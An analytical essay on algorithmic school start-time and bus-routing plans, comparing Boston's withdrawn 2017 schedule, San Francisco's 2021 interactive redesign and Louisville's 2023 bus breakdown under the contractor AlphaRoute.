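It isn't clear that anyone made racial balance an objective of the algorithm. Goodman writes that the model was meant to reduce the gap between white and minority students, while Chang told the hearing that the times would be balanced because race had played no part in setting them. Either account could explain the numbers. If the old times favored white neighborhoods, a program that changed schools' start times to improve busing and sleep, without regard to who already had the good times, would tend to spread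 them more evenly.

The NAACP and its partners, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice and a community organization in East Boston, did not dispute that the shares were equal but argued that equal shares were the wrong thing to measure. Parents of color in Boston were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so the same early dismissal would hurt them more.

At the YMCA's prices, care for two children came to roughly $270 a month for each hour of the afternoon. If school ends two hours earlier, a family that needs care for those hours pays about $540 more a month. That is a quarter of the income of the family at the poverty line and about 5 percent for a family that makes $10,000 a month. A family with a parent who can work from home in the afternoon may pay nothing. A measure based on start times gives all three families the same score.

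The fairness term in Boston's model could have supported a better measure, since it can equalize any quantity between groups, including the estimated cost of a schedule change as a share of income. To estimate that cost, the district would have needed to know what families would do if their school's hours changed, but its survey had asked only which times they liked. Goodman notes that the district's equity statement recognized that change might be especially hard for lower-income families, so officials knew about the problem but had no estimate of its size.

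The old timetable was still unfair, and the three groups didn't claim otherwise. They supported later high school starts, but objected that the district had used those later starts to justify "unrelated cuts that harm our youngest children".

The district said that it had to move elementary schools earlier in order to move high schools later. To some extent this must be true, since a bus that serves both has to serve one of them first. But the plan was also supposed to save a lot of money. Even the lowest published estimate, $12 million a year, would pay for about 120 buses at the $100,000 per bus that the district saved in the first year. Some high school students, like those at Charlestown High, took public transit, so their later start did not depend on school buses. If the district had been willing to save less, it could probably have had most of the benefit for teenagers with fewer 7:15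 starts for small children, though nobody seems to have published a timetable that shows how many fewer.

### Agreeing to goals and agreeing to a timetable

Many of the angry parents said that they supported the changes for high schools but couldn't see why their own school had to move so far. They could support the district's four goals without hypocrisy and still object to the chosen timetable, because a great many others would have served those goals about equally well, and each would have put the burden on different families.

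People can consent to a procedure in advance and be bound by a result they dislike. If ten people agree to draw lots for an unpleasant job, knowing what the job is, the one who draws it has little to complain about. Boston district officials acknowledged that most schools would have to change their start times and that some would move by two hours or more, but in Goodman's account the consultations did not make clear what such shifts would do to anyone's day. The public saw the times for particular schools a day after the vote, and parents choosing a school for the fall had to start registering on January 3.

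Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab at the time, compares the protests to a finding about self-driving cars. In surveys, people approve of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save many pedestrians, but say they would never buy one. The comparison fits families who would have lost a comfortable 8:30 start, but it fits the civil rights groups less well, because they objected to the effects on other people.

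### Who or what was at fault?

Ito changed his mind about the plan. In December 2017, he and Kade Crockford, who worked on technology and civil liberties at the ACLU of Massachusetts, criticized it in a Boston Globe op-ed. A few months later, two of the MIT researchers, who had read the op-ed, asked to meet Ito, and Crockford joined the meeting. The team showed them a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15 percent of families were white. Ito came away thinking that the plan had been better than the existing timetable, and that people would have agreed if they had understood what the algorithm was optimizing for.

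Some evidence suggests that people hadn't understood the plan. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few parents had realized that starting high schools later would mean starting younger children earlier. But it's hard to see why knowing this would have won over the parents of younger children. They might just have protested earlier, in October, which would have helped the district, though not by gaining their support. The response of the NAACP and its partners is stronger evidence against Ito's view. They knew the goals, had heard the equity analysis, and endorsed the part about high schools, but still rejected the plan for reasons that the goals left out.

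The photograph is also weak evidence, because it shows only who came to a meeting, and people with inflexible jobs and no babysitter are less likely to come. At the extra sessions the district held in the week before Christmas, parents and teachers in Mattapan and Dorchester also told officials that the changes would disrupt their lives. Ito says he isn't sure privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. He also thinks a representative group of residents should have spent several days working through the priorities. This proposal is more convincing than the prediction about what they would have concluded.

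Crockford and Ito's op-ed, whose headline began "Don't blame the algorithm", had argued that people should instead blame the city's political process, which had decided how to rank the competing interests. They were plainly right about who was responsible, because officials chose the goals and ranked them above limiting change. But the idea that the algorithm did what officials asked needs a qualification, as the Henderson school shows.

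The Henderson teaches children with serious medical and behavioral needs alongside other students, from pre-kindergarten through high school. One pupil was a three-year-old with a feeding tube and a walker, whose family needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, and the Henderson's parents and staff overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. The plan still moved the school's start from 8:30 to 7:15. Parents asked how this could have happened to a school that served both high school students and medically fragile children.

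The Henderson probably got a 7:15 start because the model treated the district's promise to parents as a weighted goal rather than a guarantee. The special education goal was one term in a sum, and it added up the preference scores of all the schools with many special education students. Gains at other schools, or savings on buses, could therefore outweigh a very bad result at the Henderson. The high school goal also counted against a 7:15 start, but not by enough to prevent it. To keep its promise, the district needed a constraint that barred large changes in start time at a list of named schools. The algorithm may well have optimized the formula correctly, but the formula did not match what officials had told parents.

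Someone who spent five minutes reading the list of start times might have caught the problem, and one Henderson parent wondered whether anyone had. The list came out within a day of the vote, and schools had no public opportunity to object that their times made no sense.

Goodman's explanation accounts for more of the record than the others. She thinks the district gave too little weight to stability, and that families had no way to try out the model and nowhere to appeal. Chang's letter supports the first part, since it gives disruption as the reason for the withdrawal. So does Wu's main demand, that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

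Wu's rule would have been easy to write as a constraint limiting the program to times within 60 minutes of a school's current one. The median change in the plan was an hour, so the rule would also have excluded much of it. A school going from 9:30 to 7:15 would have needed three years, with a new schedule each fall, but high schools could have moved from 7:30 to 8:30 at once. Some parents might have preferred a single big change with two years to prepare. Goodman suggests phasing in the plan, though that would also have kept the old, unequal times in use longer.

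Letting schools appeal their start times would have been technically feasible but hard to do fairly. The district's website offered families after-school programs, letters to their employers and a transfer to another school but, as the Dorchester Reporter observed, it did not offer to go back to the computer and adjust one school's time. The routing program could work out the buses for any timetable in half an hour, so officials could have told the Henderson what an 8:30 start would cost and which other schools would have to move. But Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when districts change times one school at a time, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit the most. A principal had made the same point during the consultation: "Please don't give preference to certain schools". An appeal process that published the cost of every exception, and set the same cost limit for every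 school, would at least make favoritism visible.

Goodman also acknowledges that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, no matter how it was explained. We can't rule this out from the record because the district never tried a second version.

### Could the formula have included siblings?

The researchers' answer to the objections was that the formula could include them as further objectives. The sibling penalty is easy to write out. For two schools *S* and *S*′ that start at *t* and *t*′, let

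cost(*S*, *t*, *S*′, *t*′) = *n*(*S*, *S*′) · |*t* − *t*′|

where *n*(*S*, *S*′) is the number of families with children at both schools. A pair of schools with 40 shared families and start times 75 minutes apart adds 3,000 to the total, and a pair with no shared families adds nothing.

Penalties based on the gap between each pair of start times can work for a family with children at three schools. Suppose the schools start at 7:15, 8:30 and 9:15. The gaps are 75, 45 and 120 minutes, which add up to 240, twice the time between the first bell and the last. This is true for any three start times, because the two shorter gaps always add up to the longest one. If the modeler halves the weight for these families, the total equals the time between their first and last bells. The formula is no longer exact for four schools, but few families have children at that many.

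The order in which siblings finish school can matter more than the length of the gap between them. A family might have a teenager at Charlestown High and a small child at the Mendell. Under the old timetable, the teenager finished at 1:50 and the child at 4:10, a gap of 140 minutes. Under the new one, the child would finish at 1:55 and the teenager at 2:50, a gap of 55 minutes. The formula counts this as a big improvement, but the teenager used to be free in time to collect the child, and now the child would get out almost an hour before the teenager.

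In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, issued after the district withdrew the new start times, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee asked the district to find later high school times that would interfere less with students' jobs and with older students' care of younger siblings. They said they had heard this concern from high school students and their parents. Neither group had mentioned it in the first statement, about a week earlier.

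The model could also account for siblings at different schools, because it allows a separate penalty for every combination of two start times. A modeler could set a higher penalty when the younger child gets out first. But a parent who drives both children wants the two schools to start at close to the same time, whichever is first, and enrollment records don't show which families have which preference, so the district would have to ask them. It would also have to spend more on buses, because the sibling term favors close start times while the bus objective favors spreading them out.

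The researchers were right that their formula could accommodate most of the objections, but it didn't help the district find them. Boston learned what to put in the specification by publishing a timetable and seeing who objected. That method is effective, but it is a poor one to use nine months before the times take effect. If the December list had been a draft, with an announced date for a second run, the same protests would have been the most useful information the district collected.

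### Start times in Boston since 2017

Chang promised a new schedule for later years but resigned before there was one. In 2018 the researchers helped the Boston Globe build an online simulation that let readers change the priorities and see the effect on start times. This was roughly the tool that Ito and Goodman thought families should have had. Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, reported in 2019 that no sweeping change had followed. The district kept using the bus routing program each summer, and staff adjusted the routes by hand during the year.

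Late buses then created pressure for change. In 2022 the city agreed with the state education department that 95 percent of buses would arrive on time each month. The Council of the Great City Schools' *Review of the Student Transportation Program of the Boston Public Schools* (2022), which the agreement called for, found that Boston still officially had three tiers but that many schools ignored them. The reviewers advised the district to put every school on a consistent three-tier schedule, and expected resistance. They thought that Boston's many different start times complicated the system and left too little room for efficient routing. This reasoning conflicts with the 2017 plan, which spread schools over ten start times. In the researchers' simulations, extra start times had saved slightly on buses.

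The city took the advice, and by April 2025 almost all of its schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that most buses could make three runs in a morning. Mayor Michelle Wu announced this in the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement*. The three start times are the same as in 1990. In March 2025, 94 percent of morning buses were on time, the best month since the start of the pandemic, though new contracts, more drivers and a GPS app will have contributed as well.

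Even with a three-tier schedule, the district has to decide which schools start first. Boston does not appear to have made another citywide attempt to start its high schools later. When classes began in September 2026, parents were still worried about late buses, as they had been for years. GBH News' *Parents, students approach Boston's first day of school with excitement* (2026) reports that 66 percent of buses arrived on time on the first day of the previous school year, about twice the share of the year before.

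## San Francisco 2021: the same researchers try again

In December 2020, while San Francisco's students were still learning from home, the school district's chief of operations contacted Arthur Delarue about a new state law. In 2019 California had become the first state to set minimum start times, 8:00 for middle schools and 8:30 for high schools. Districts had until July 1, 2022 to comply, and rural schools were exempt. San Francisco had 133 schools and more than 50,000 students. Before the pandemic, its schools had as many as 18 start times (19 by the district's count), from 7:40 to 9:30.

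Boston's officials had to choose how much weight to give teenagers' early mornings against busing and the needs of younger children, and anyone who disliked the choice could blame them. California's legislature had made later starts a constraint, so San Francisco only had to find a way to meet it.

Delarue worked on the problem with Sébastien Martin, the other former doctoral student from the Boston team, and Zhen Lian, now at Yale. After Boston withdrew its plan, Delarue had concluded that keeping bus costs down mattered less than letting people who know a district "explore what's possible and what they want", according to an article from UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches.

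### Settling for good enough

In San Francisco, the researchers looked for schedules that were "good enough", meaning they would not badly overrun the bus budget, rather than for the best one. This let them use a much simpler estimate of bus costs. Producing an optimized schedule took tens of seconds, compared with about 30 minutes in Boston.

At 30 seconds each, 3,000 runs take about a day on one computer, instead of the two months they would take at half an hour each. This speed let the researchers assemble a few thousand good schedules out of an enormous number of possible ones.

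A collection like this is useful because many timetables cost almost the same. The toy district had one exact tie, but a real city has many near-ties, timetables that start different schools first and whose costs differ by less than the error in the estimate. A program that returns only the cheapest timetable picks one of these more or less by accident. Officials who can see all of them can choose on other grounds and give up very little money.

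The researchers built a Google spreadsheet in which an official ticked boxes for the conditions a schedule had to meet, and the spreadsheet returned the best schedules that met them. After seeing what was wrong with those, the official could tick another box or clear one. This is interactive optimization, in which decision-makers repeatedly change goals and constraints and immediately see new solutions. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), officials could see how each choice affected bus costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines. The idea is much older than its use in schools. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025), the researchers' paper on the project, cites a 1972 article by Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg that applied an interactive method to running a university department.

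Each added condition can rule out many schedules. If half of the schedules meet any given condition, and the conditions are unrelated, eight conditions reduce 3,000 schedules to about 12, and twelve may leave none. So the schedules have to differ in many ways, and the program has to be fast enough to make new ones when none are left.

### Two teams that wait for each other

In an abstract for a talk on the project, Lian described a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Policymakers understand the objectives and constraints but can't solve the optimization problem, and the researchers who can solve it don't know enough about the district to say what to solve for. Officials can't rank their goals until they know what each one would require them to give up, and researchers can't work that out until they know the goals.

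Lian, Delarue and Martin built a simple mathematical model of this relationship and concluded from it that making the two teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either team more productive. As an invented example, suppose officials need to see and react to 20 timetables before they know what they want. They spend a day on each one, and the researchers then need three days to understand the request, change the code, run it and arrange a meeting.

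| What changes | Working days needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| Officials work twice as fast | 70 |
| Researchers work twice as fast | 50 |
| Researchers spend 15 days building a tool, and officials then work alone | 35 |

If the computer runs for half an hour in each round, even an instant algorithm would save only ten hours in all. The delay may also affect the result, because at four days a round, busy officials might stop after five or six timetables and accept one they would have rejected had they continued.

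UVA Darden quotes the researchers' advice to spend on tools that officials can use themselves before spending on a faster algorithm. This advice is convincing for a district that already has a fast algorithm. But San Francisco's tool depended on having one, since nobody will tick a box and wait half an hour for the result, and *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* presents the fast algorithm as half of its framework.

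A more serious limitation is that the model has only two teams and leaves out families. A spreadsheet in the district office does not shorten the wait for their feedback. If officials held a month of public meetings after each timetable, the 20 rounds would take more than a year and a half however good the tool was. Boston's consultations had produced goals but had not given families a timetable to react to, so a better tool for officials would have fixed only part of what went wrong there.

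### The new schedule

By April 2021 the district had decided that every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, with 50-minute gaps so that one bus could serve three schools. State law limited middle and high schools to the two later times, so the 7:50 starts had to go to younger children. The schedule also gave many neighboring elementary schools the same afternoon finish time so that their teachers could train together. Boston's four goals included nothing like this, and people who run schools may think of such a requirement only when they see a timetable.

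The researchers put the saving at nearly $5.5 million a year. In its May 2021 announcement, the school district predicted about $3 million (SFUSD, 2021). The figures may differ because the district's was a forecast.

*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes the result as an update to the schedules of all 133 schools, but start times stayed the same at 48 of the 127 schools listed in SFUSD's announcement. They moved by less than 10 minutes at nine schools, by 15 to 30 minutes at 18, by 40 to 50 minutes at 37, and by an hour or more at 15. These changes were much gentler than the ones Boston had planned.

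| | Boston's plan, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 84% | 62% |
| Median change | 1 hour | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Earliest start | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Notice before the first day | 9 months | 12 weeks |

San Francisco's median change rises to between 40 and 50 minutes if we leave out the schools whose start times didn't change. Three K–8 schools got an extra year and moved to 9:30 in the fall of 2022. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the district's three start times.

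### The 2022 survey

In late April 2022, about eight months after the change, the district began emailing a three-minute survey on start times to families and staff at elementary and K–8 schools. The survey was voluntary, and each link worked only once (SFUSD, 2022). The district wanted the answers partly to help it draw new elementary school zones. It didn't survey the high schools, so the results don't cover the teenagers California's law was meant to help.

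*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* cites "a comprehensive survey of approximately 27,000 parents and staff", and INFORMS reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 approved of the changes. These figures are more likely the numbers of people asked than the numbers who answered. Shrey Patel's *Surprise?*, a Georgia Tech student's analysis of the survey, counts 6,304 responses, of which 531 left the question about satisfaction blank. If about 27,000 people were asked, the response rate would be 23 percent, which fits the rates Patel reports for individual schools, from under 10 percent to almost 50. It also seems unlikely that a district with a little over 50,000 students in all grades collected 27,000 replies from its younger children's schools alone.

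Probably about a fifth of the people asked said how satisfied they were. Their average was 3.26 on a scale from 1 ("very unsatisfied") to 5 ("very satisfied"), slightly above neutral. That average is possible with or without the reported majority. It would be 3.26 if 26 percent were somewhat satisfied and the rest neutral, and nearly the same if 57 percent were very satisfied and 43 percent very unsatisfied. Any majority would also be only of those who answered. If 55 percent of them approved, that would be about 12 percent of everyone the district asked.

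Satisfaction averaged 3.41 among Asian respondents and 3.24 among white respondents, but 2.98 among African American respondents and 2.90 among American Indian or Alaska Native respondents, both just below neutral. When Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population, the overall average rose by at most 0.04, so the mix of groups is an unlikely source of error. Reweighting can't show whether respondents felt the same as people in their group who didn't respond. Satisfaction was slightly lower at schools where more people responded, which may mean that unhappy families were more likely to answer. If so, the true average is higher than 3.26.

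People cared most about whether they got the start time they wanted. Parents whose school had their first choice among the three times averaged 4.09, those with their second choice 2.73, and those with their third choice 1.84. If these averages cover the same people as the overall average, between 39 and 63 percent had their first choice. For example, half of the parents could have had their first choice, a third their second and a sixth their third.

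Patel also found that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute later a school started. A 50-minute delay would therefore lower it by about a point and a half, which seems too large to take literally, but the direction is plausible. Parents who have to be at work by 9:00 need someone to look after a child whose school opens at 9:30. In the California School Boards Association's *Late Start Report 2024* (2024), participants described needing extra morning staff for this reason. Boston's parents had protested mostly about early starts for young children, but late starts evidently cause problems too, and an objective that penalized only early starts would not account for them.

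The survey is weak evidence about how the district made its decision, because a parent who got a convenient time would report being satisfied even if the process had ignored families. We also can't compare the result with the protests in Boston, where people were reacting to a list they had seen for a few days. San Francisco's families had lived with their new times for most of a school year and had arranged their lives around them. If Boston's plan had gone ahead, a survey in the spring of 2019 might also have found the average parent a little above neutral.

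### Who used the spreadsheet?

Accounts of the project differ on whether families used the tool. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), which uses the San Francisco case to test chatbots, says that the researchers built tools for "principals, parents, administrators, transportation coordinators", and that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded. Martin worked on both projects and should have direct knowledge of them. But the researchers' own paper says the approach let "policymakers" explore the solutions. UVA Darden and the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also refer to policymakers, and INFORMS refers to "district leaders".

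Most of the evidence therefore suggests that district staff explored schedules on families' behalf, though parents may have tried the tool or advised the people using it. The timing fits this, since the district finished the schedule about four months after its first call to Delarue, while its schools were mostly or entirely online. Families then had 12 weeks' notice, much less than in Boston.

This makes San Francisco a good example of eliciting values from officials, but a doubtful example of eliciting them from the public. The two groups are easy to confuse because "stakeholder" can mean either one. Officials who tick boxes can discover that they care about teachers' training time, but they are less likely to learn that a teenager picks up a younger sister from school unless somebody tells them.

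Working with tick boxes also leaves less of a record. Boston could have published its numerical weights, and critics could then have asked for different ones. When officials choose from several good schedules, their weights stay implicit. San Francisco could compensate by publishing the runners-up with their costs and the reasons for rejecting them.

### Did the method make the difference?

Lian, Delarue and Martin call San Francisco's schedule the first optimization-driven start-time change in the United States and attribute it to their framework. They have since made the case to a wider audience in Brookings' *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets*. San Francisco succeeded where Boston had failed, but the tool was only one of several differences between the two cities.

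School boards that want later high school start times usually have to defend them against parents who prefer the old ones, but California law required the change. Every district with non-rural middle or high schools had to comply by the fall of 2022, and presumably most did so without this spreadsheet. San Francisco's high schools would have started later by then anyway. At most, the tool explains why the change came a year early, the savings, and the choice of which younger children would start when.

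The savings are the strongest part of the claim, since the law didn't require any. But going from 18 or 19 start times to three evenly spaced ones should save buses even if done by hand. In the Boston team's simulated district, letting the algorithm choose the tiers required only about 10 percent fewer buses than spreading trips evenly over them. If San Francisco was similar, adopting three tiers may account for a good part of the $5.5 million.

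The pandemic also helped. Boston's families had been defending their current routines, but San Francisco's schools had not used their old schedules for over a year, and most had changed their hours once for remote teaching and again when students came back. Delarue called it "an opportunity to start with a clean slate". The district announced the new times together with the full reopening of its schools, which many parents had been waiting for. KQED's *San Francisco, Berkeley Schools Plan to Fully Reopen in the Fall* led with the reopening.

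Other cities offer only loose comparisons. Philadelphia also moved most of its schools to three start times in the fall of 2021, and parents there were confused and upset, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule with more than 3 start times* (2021). The head of the principals' union said in Chalkbeat's *Philadelphia school officials face community questions over school start time upheaval* that school leaders had been "blindsided". Making the change as schools reopened was not enough to prevent complaints, though some may have been about the incomplete list of times that Philadelphia posted in July and then took down. The district still went ahead. Seattle proposed new times for 2022–23, a year after San Francisco's change, and dropped most of them after hearing from worried families, as Seattle Public Schools' *Start times for 2022-23 school year update* explains.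 These cases are consistent with the idea that introducing a plan as schools reopen helps it survive, with or without a good tool.

The smaller changes are harder to interpret. They may have been luck, because San Francisco's schools already started between 7:40 and 9:30 and 48 of them already fitted the new pattern, so almost any sensible timetable may have been less disruptive than Boston's. But officials could also see the disruption that each schedule would cause, and may have used the tool to avoid the worst of it, as Boston's critics had wanted. The researchers' few thousand schedules could help settle this. If nearly all of the cheap ones moved schools as little as the one the district picked, the changes were small mostly because of the existing start times. If many of them would have moved schools by an hour or more, the officials' choice probably prevented some of the disruption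 that Boston faced.

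## Louisville 2023: how a bus-routing brief changed between district and contractor

The school district in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its bus-routing requirements to a contractor on a written form, and the staff who ran its buses first saw the finished routes less than a month before school began. San Francisco's officials, by contrast, could tick a box and see new schedules within a minute.

Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville and its suburbs, had about 96,000 students and listed 65,000 of them as bus riders. It began using the new routes on August 9, 2023, the first day of the school year. *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change* (Schreiner, Lovan and Loller, 2023) describes two sisters in first and third grade whose morning bus never came. Their afternoon bus was almost two hours late, and they got home at 9:15 p.m., hungry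 and frightened. The last children arrived near 10 p.m. The district canceled classes, and students missed more than a week before schools began reopening in stages on August 18.

Late arrivals became more common as the morning went on. Among arrivals recorded by GPS trackers, 45 percent were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74 percent at those starting at 8:40, and 82 percent at those starting at 9:40. In the afternoon, 57 percent of buses reached their schools after dismissal, and 16 percent were more than 45 minutes late. These figures come from Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the school board commissioned and released in March 2024. The auditors warn that some of the late arrivals may be false readings, because several bus depots are close to schools, but they doubt that all of them are.

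### Three changes on one morning

The district changed its student assignment plan, start times and bus routes on the same day. The new assignment plan let families in West Louisville choose a school near home. Before, many of their children had to attend one far away. The new timetable replaced two main start times with three, at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, and put some schools at six other times. The district was short of drivers and had hired a company, AlphaRoute, to produce the routes.

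The assignment plan made the shortage worse. Students already enrolled could stay at their schools under the old boundaries, so buses had to serve both the old and new maps. Staff estimated that this would take 100 to 125 more routes. The district had finished the previous year with 731 routes, and AlphaRoute's July plan used 567 buses. If the estimates were right, those 567 buses had to do work that would otherwise have needed more than 830, a reduction of about a third. The Boston researchers had calculated a similar reduction for their city, but Boston cut only 50 buses in the first year.

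Keeping the old system was also risky. In 2021–22, about 300 routes included a double run, in which one bus made two trips to bring students to the same school. As a result, thousands of children missed class time.

The school board never considered the three changes as one decision. It approved the assignment plan in June 2022. In February 2023, staff first mentioned that the plan would need more routes, without saying how many, and the board approved the start times in March. Staff had expected since November 2022 to begin the year with about 550 drivers, well short of the 650 they wanted, but they do not appear to have told the board. Prismatic Services objects that presenting the new start times as a necessary consequence of an earlier vote denied the board the chance to consider them properly.

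### The company from Boston

AlphaRoute grew out of the Boston project. According to INFORMS, publicity about that work led dozens of policymakers to contact the MIT team. Dynamic Ideas, a company started by Dimitris Bertsimas, developed new software for school transportation. It signed its first contract with Louisville in June 2021 and later did business there as AlphaRoute.

John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's co-founder and chief executive, had been the client in Boston. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) identify him as the former chief operating officer of Boston Public Schools in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*. K-12 Dive named him as a Boston schools official in its report on the MIT team's continuing work there, and he co-wrote a paper on Boston's bus routes (Eger, Hanlon and Martin, 2020). He is almost certainly the John Hanlon whom Bertsimas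 and colleagues thanked in their 2019 paper. It is less clear how much of the Boston algorithm remained in the software AlphaRoute used for Louisville.

Louisville hired AlphaRoute without competitive bids, on the grounds that nobody else could plan routes and start times together. The company wrote the letters justifying this, and the auditors found no sign that district staff had checked its references. Checking with two cities in neighboring Ohio could have revealed problems. Columbus began running AlphaRoute's routes in the fall of 2022 but went back to its previous software during the year because staff couldn't make changes quickly enough. Loller and colleagues report that Cincinnati was dissatisfied with the company's recommendations and had to reroute and inspect every stop.

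Louisville couldn't have known this when it signed its first contract with AlphaRoute in 2021. But it made further agreements with the company in November 2022 and March 2023, and by then it might have found out by calling Columbus. The district paid AlphaRoute $858,167 in all.

### What the district wrote and what the contractor noted

AlphaRoute began by sending the district a spreadsheet of questions about its objectives, constraints and policies. It promised to optimize for the objectives the district chose, within its constraints. Staff filled in the spreadsheet in four columns, called frameworks, one for each timetable they wanted to compare. Two of the columns turned out to be the same. AlphaRoute later added its own notes to the spreadsheet.

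The district gave the same primary objective in all four columns: "Increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience". It explained in brackets that this meant later start times for middle and high schools, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note on this answer began with "reduce bus count", followed by moving ordinary middle and high schools past 8:00 and putting magnet schools, which have specialized programs and draw students from a wide area, in the earliest or latest tier. AlphaRoute didn't mention crowding or ride length in the note.

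The district had described efficiency as a means to a better experience for students, but the note kept efficiency and left out part of that goal. The reading was defensible, because the driver shortage was the reason for the contract and "efficiency" in school busing usually means fewer buses. But a plan can reduce the number of buses by making children ride longer, so the two versions can lead to opposite plans.

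A driver shortage can also be written as a constraint. A district that expects 550 drivers can't run 600 buses, but it doesn't need to get down to 500, and it can use the other 50 drivers to shorten rides. An algorithm that minimizes the number of buses will keep cutting instead. Louisville had no spare drivers, since even the July plan needed 567 buses. A constraint would still have helped, because the district would have learned that its requirements were incompatible when the program found no plan within the limit. Minimizing the number of buses always produces a plan, even when there are too few drivers for it.

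Later starts for teenagers remained a goal in the note, but the timetable achieved it poorly. Ten high schools and 12 middle schools stayed at 7:40, while 16 moved to 8:40 and two to 9:40. The auditors used maps to find several possible swaps of start times. Atherton High School, for example, started at 7:40 and used 23 morning buses, while two nearby elementary schools, Goldsmith and Klondike Lane, started at 9:40 and used 23 between them. Nobody ran the routes for these swaps, so their cost is uncertain, but it isn't clear that anyone had looked for such swaps before.

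A staff member also wrote on the form that magnet students could have the "least desirable times since this is by choice". This was a single remark in a spreadsheet cell, but it gave magnet students less weight than others, though without a number. The board might have agreed with it, but the presentations to the board covered broad goals and included little about trade-offs.

### Numbers that changed

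Further down the form, AlphaRoute replaced many of the district's figures with its own. The table compares AlphaRoute's notes with the district's answers in the first framework.

| | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
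| Arrival before the dismissal bell | 15–20 minutes ideally, some later | 0 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |
| Middle school students on a bus | 66, ideally not three to a seat | 60 |
| High school students on a bus | 66, ideally not three to a seat | 55 |

The last two changes favored students. These lower limits address the district's concern about crowding, although Prismatic Services criticizes AlphaRoute for ignoring it. The auditors also found that some runs later exceeded the limits. All the other changes made it easier to plan with fewer buses.

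Some of these numbers are choices and others are facts. A district can choose to allow rides of up to 70 minutes, but it can't choose how long a child takes to board. If boarding takes ten seconds per child, a schedule based on five will be wrong.

Suppose a bus makes 12 stops and picks up 48 students. The district's figures put its total time at stops at 12 × 60 + 48 × 10 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. AlphaRoute's figures put it at 12 × 30 + 48 × 5 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. If the district was right, every run like this takes 10 minutes longer than planned. The next table shows one bus making three such runs with no spare time between them.

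| School's bell | Planned arrival | Delay so far | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 7:35 | 10 minutes | 7:45 |
| 8:40 | 8:35 | 20 minutes | 8:55 |
| 9:40 | 9:35 | 30 minutes | 10:05 |

The bus is 5 minutes late for the first school, 15 for the second and 25 for the third. If the plan had kept the district's margin of at least 15 minutes before the bell, the bus would be on time for the first school and 5 and 15 minutes late for the others. The shorter margin removed much of the protection against the error in loading times.

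The actual schedule gave many drivers more runs than this. Drivers had been used to two runs, but when auditors counted in January 2024, most buses made three in the morning, and 324 of the 564 afternoon buses made four or five.

Nobody seems to have established which loading times were right. The district's three question marks suggest that whoever completed the form was guessing. AlphaRoute may have had good reasons for its figures, perhaps from other cities, but the audit records none. *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout*, from the local public radio newsroom LPM News, confirms that the company went ahead with 30 seconds per stop.

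A question mark beside a figure on a form should prompt someone to check it. An employee with a stopwatch could have timed a few dozen stops in a week. The contractor could also have made a plan with each figure and told the district how the number of buses differed. Once "60?" became 30, the calculation no longer reflected the doubt, which was as justified as before.

Optimization makes this kind of error more harmful. People who draw routes by hand usually leave some spare minutes, if only because they can't find the tightest plan. A program that minimizes the number of buses uses those minutes up. Loller and colleagues report that a few days after the breakdown, Superintendent Marty Pollio said the old schedule had been able to absorb some mistakes and the new one could not. Andrew Gelman remarked about Louisville that the choice of what to optimize usually matters more than the method.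 That is true of the district's objective, but a better objective with the same loading times would still have produced late buses.

### Four months later

In December 2023, after the district had spent months repairing the routes, the auditors surveyed principals and received 109 responses. The principals reported when their last bus arrived in the morning.

| Last morning bus | Schools starting 7:40–8:10 | 8:40–9:30 | 9:40–10:40 |
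|---|---|---|---|
| By the bell | 56% | 3% | 0% |
| About 10–20 minutes late | 19% | 32% | 21% |
| 21–30 minutes late | 19% | 30% | 29% |
| More than 30 minutes late | 6% | 35% | 39% |

The last bus came more than an hour after dismissal at 31 percent of the earliest schools and at over half of the others. About three-quarters of principals said transportation was worse than the year before.

This is the pattern we would expect if each run took longer than planned. Traffic, wrong turns and missing drivers also delay every later run, so the pattern doesn't show that loading times were the cause. The question was about the last bus, so the answers describe each school's worst case. When the auditors visited schools in January, they found late buses at all three main start times, with no clear difference between them, but they observed only 12 schools in the morning.

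### An exception that became the rule

The form included a question about how long after dismissal a bus could arrive to collect students. The district was allowing 55 minutes at the time and said that less would be better. In the second framework, the district entered 40 minutes. Some staff told the auditors they believed AlphaRoute knew that 40 minutes was for exceptional cases only. But in a draft sent in January 2023, the company treated 40 minutes as generally acceptable, and the district didn't correct this.

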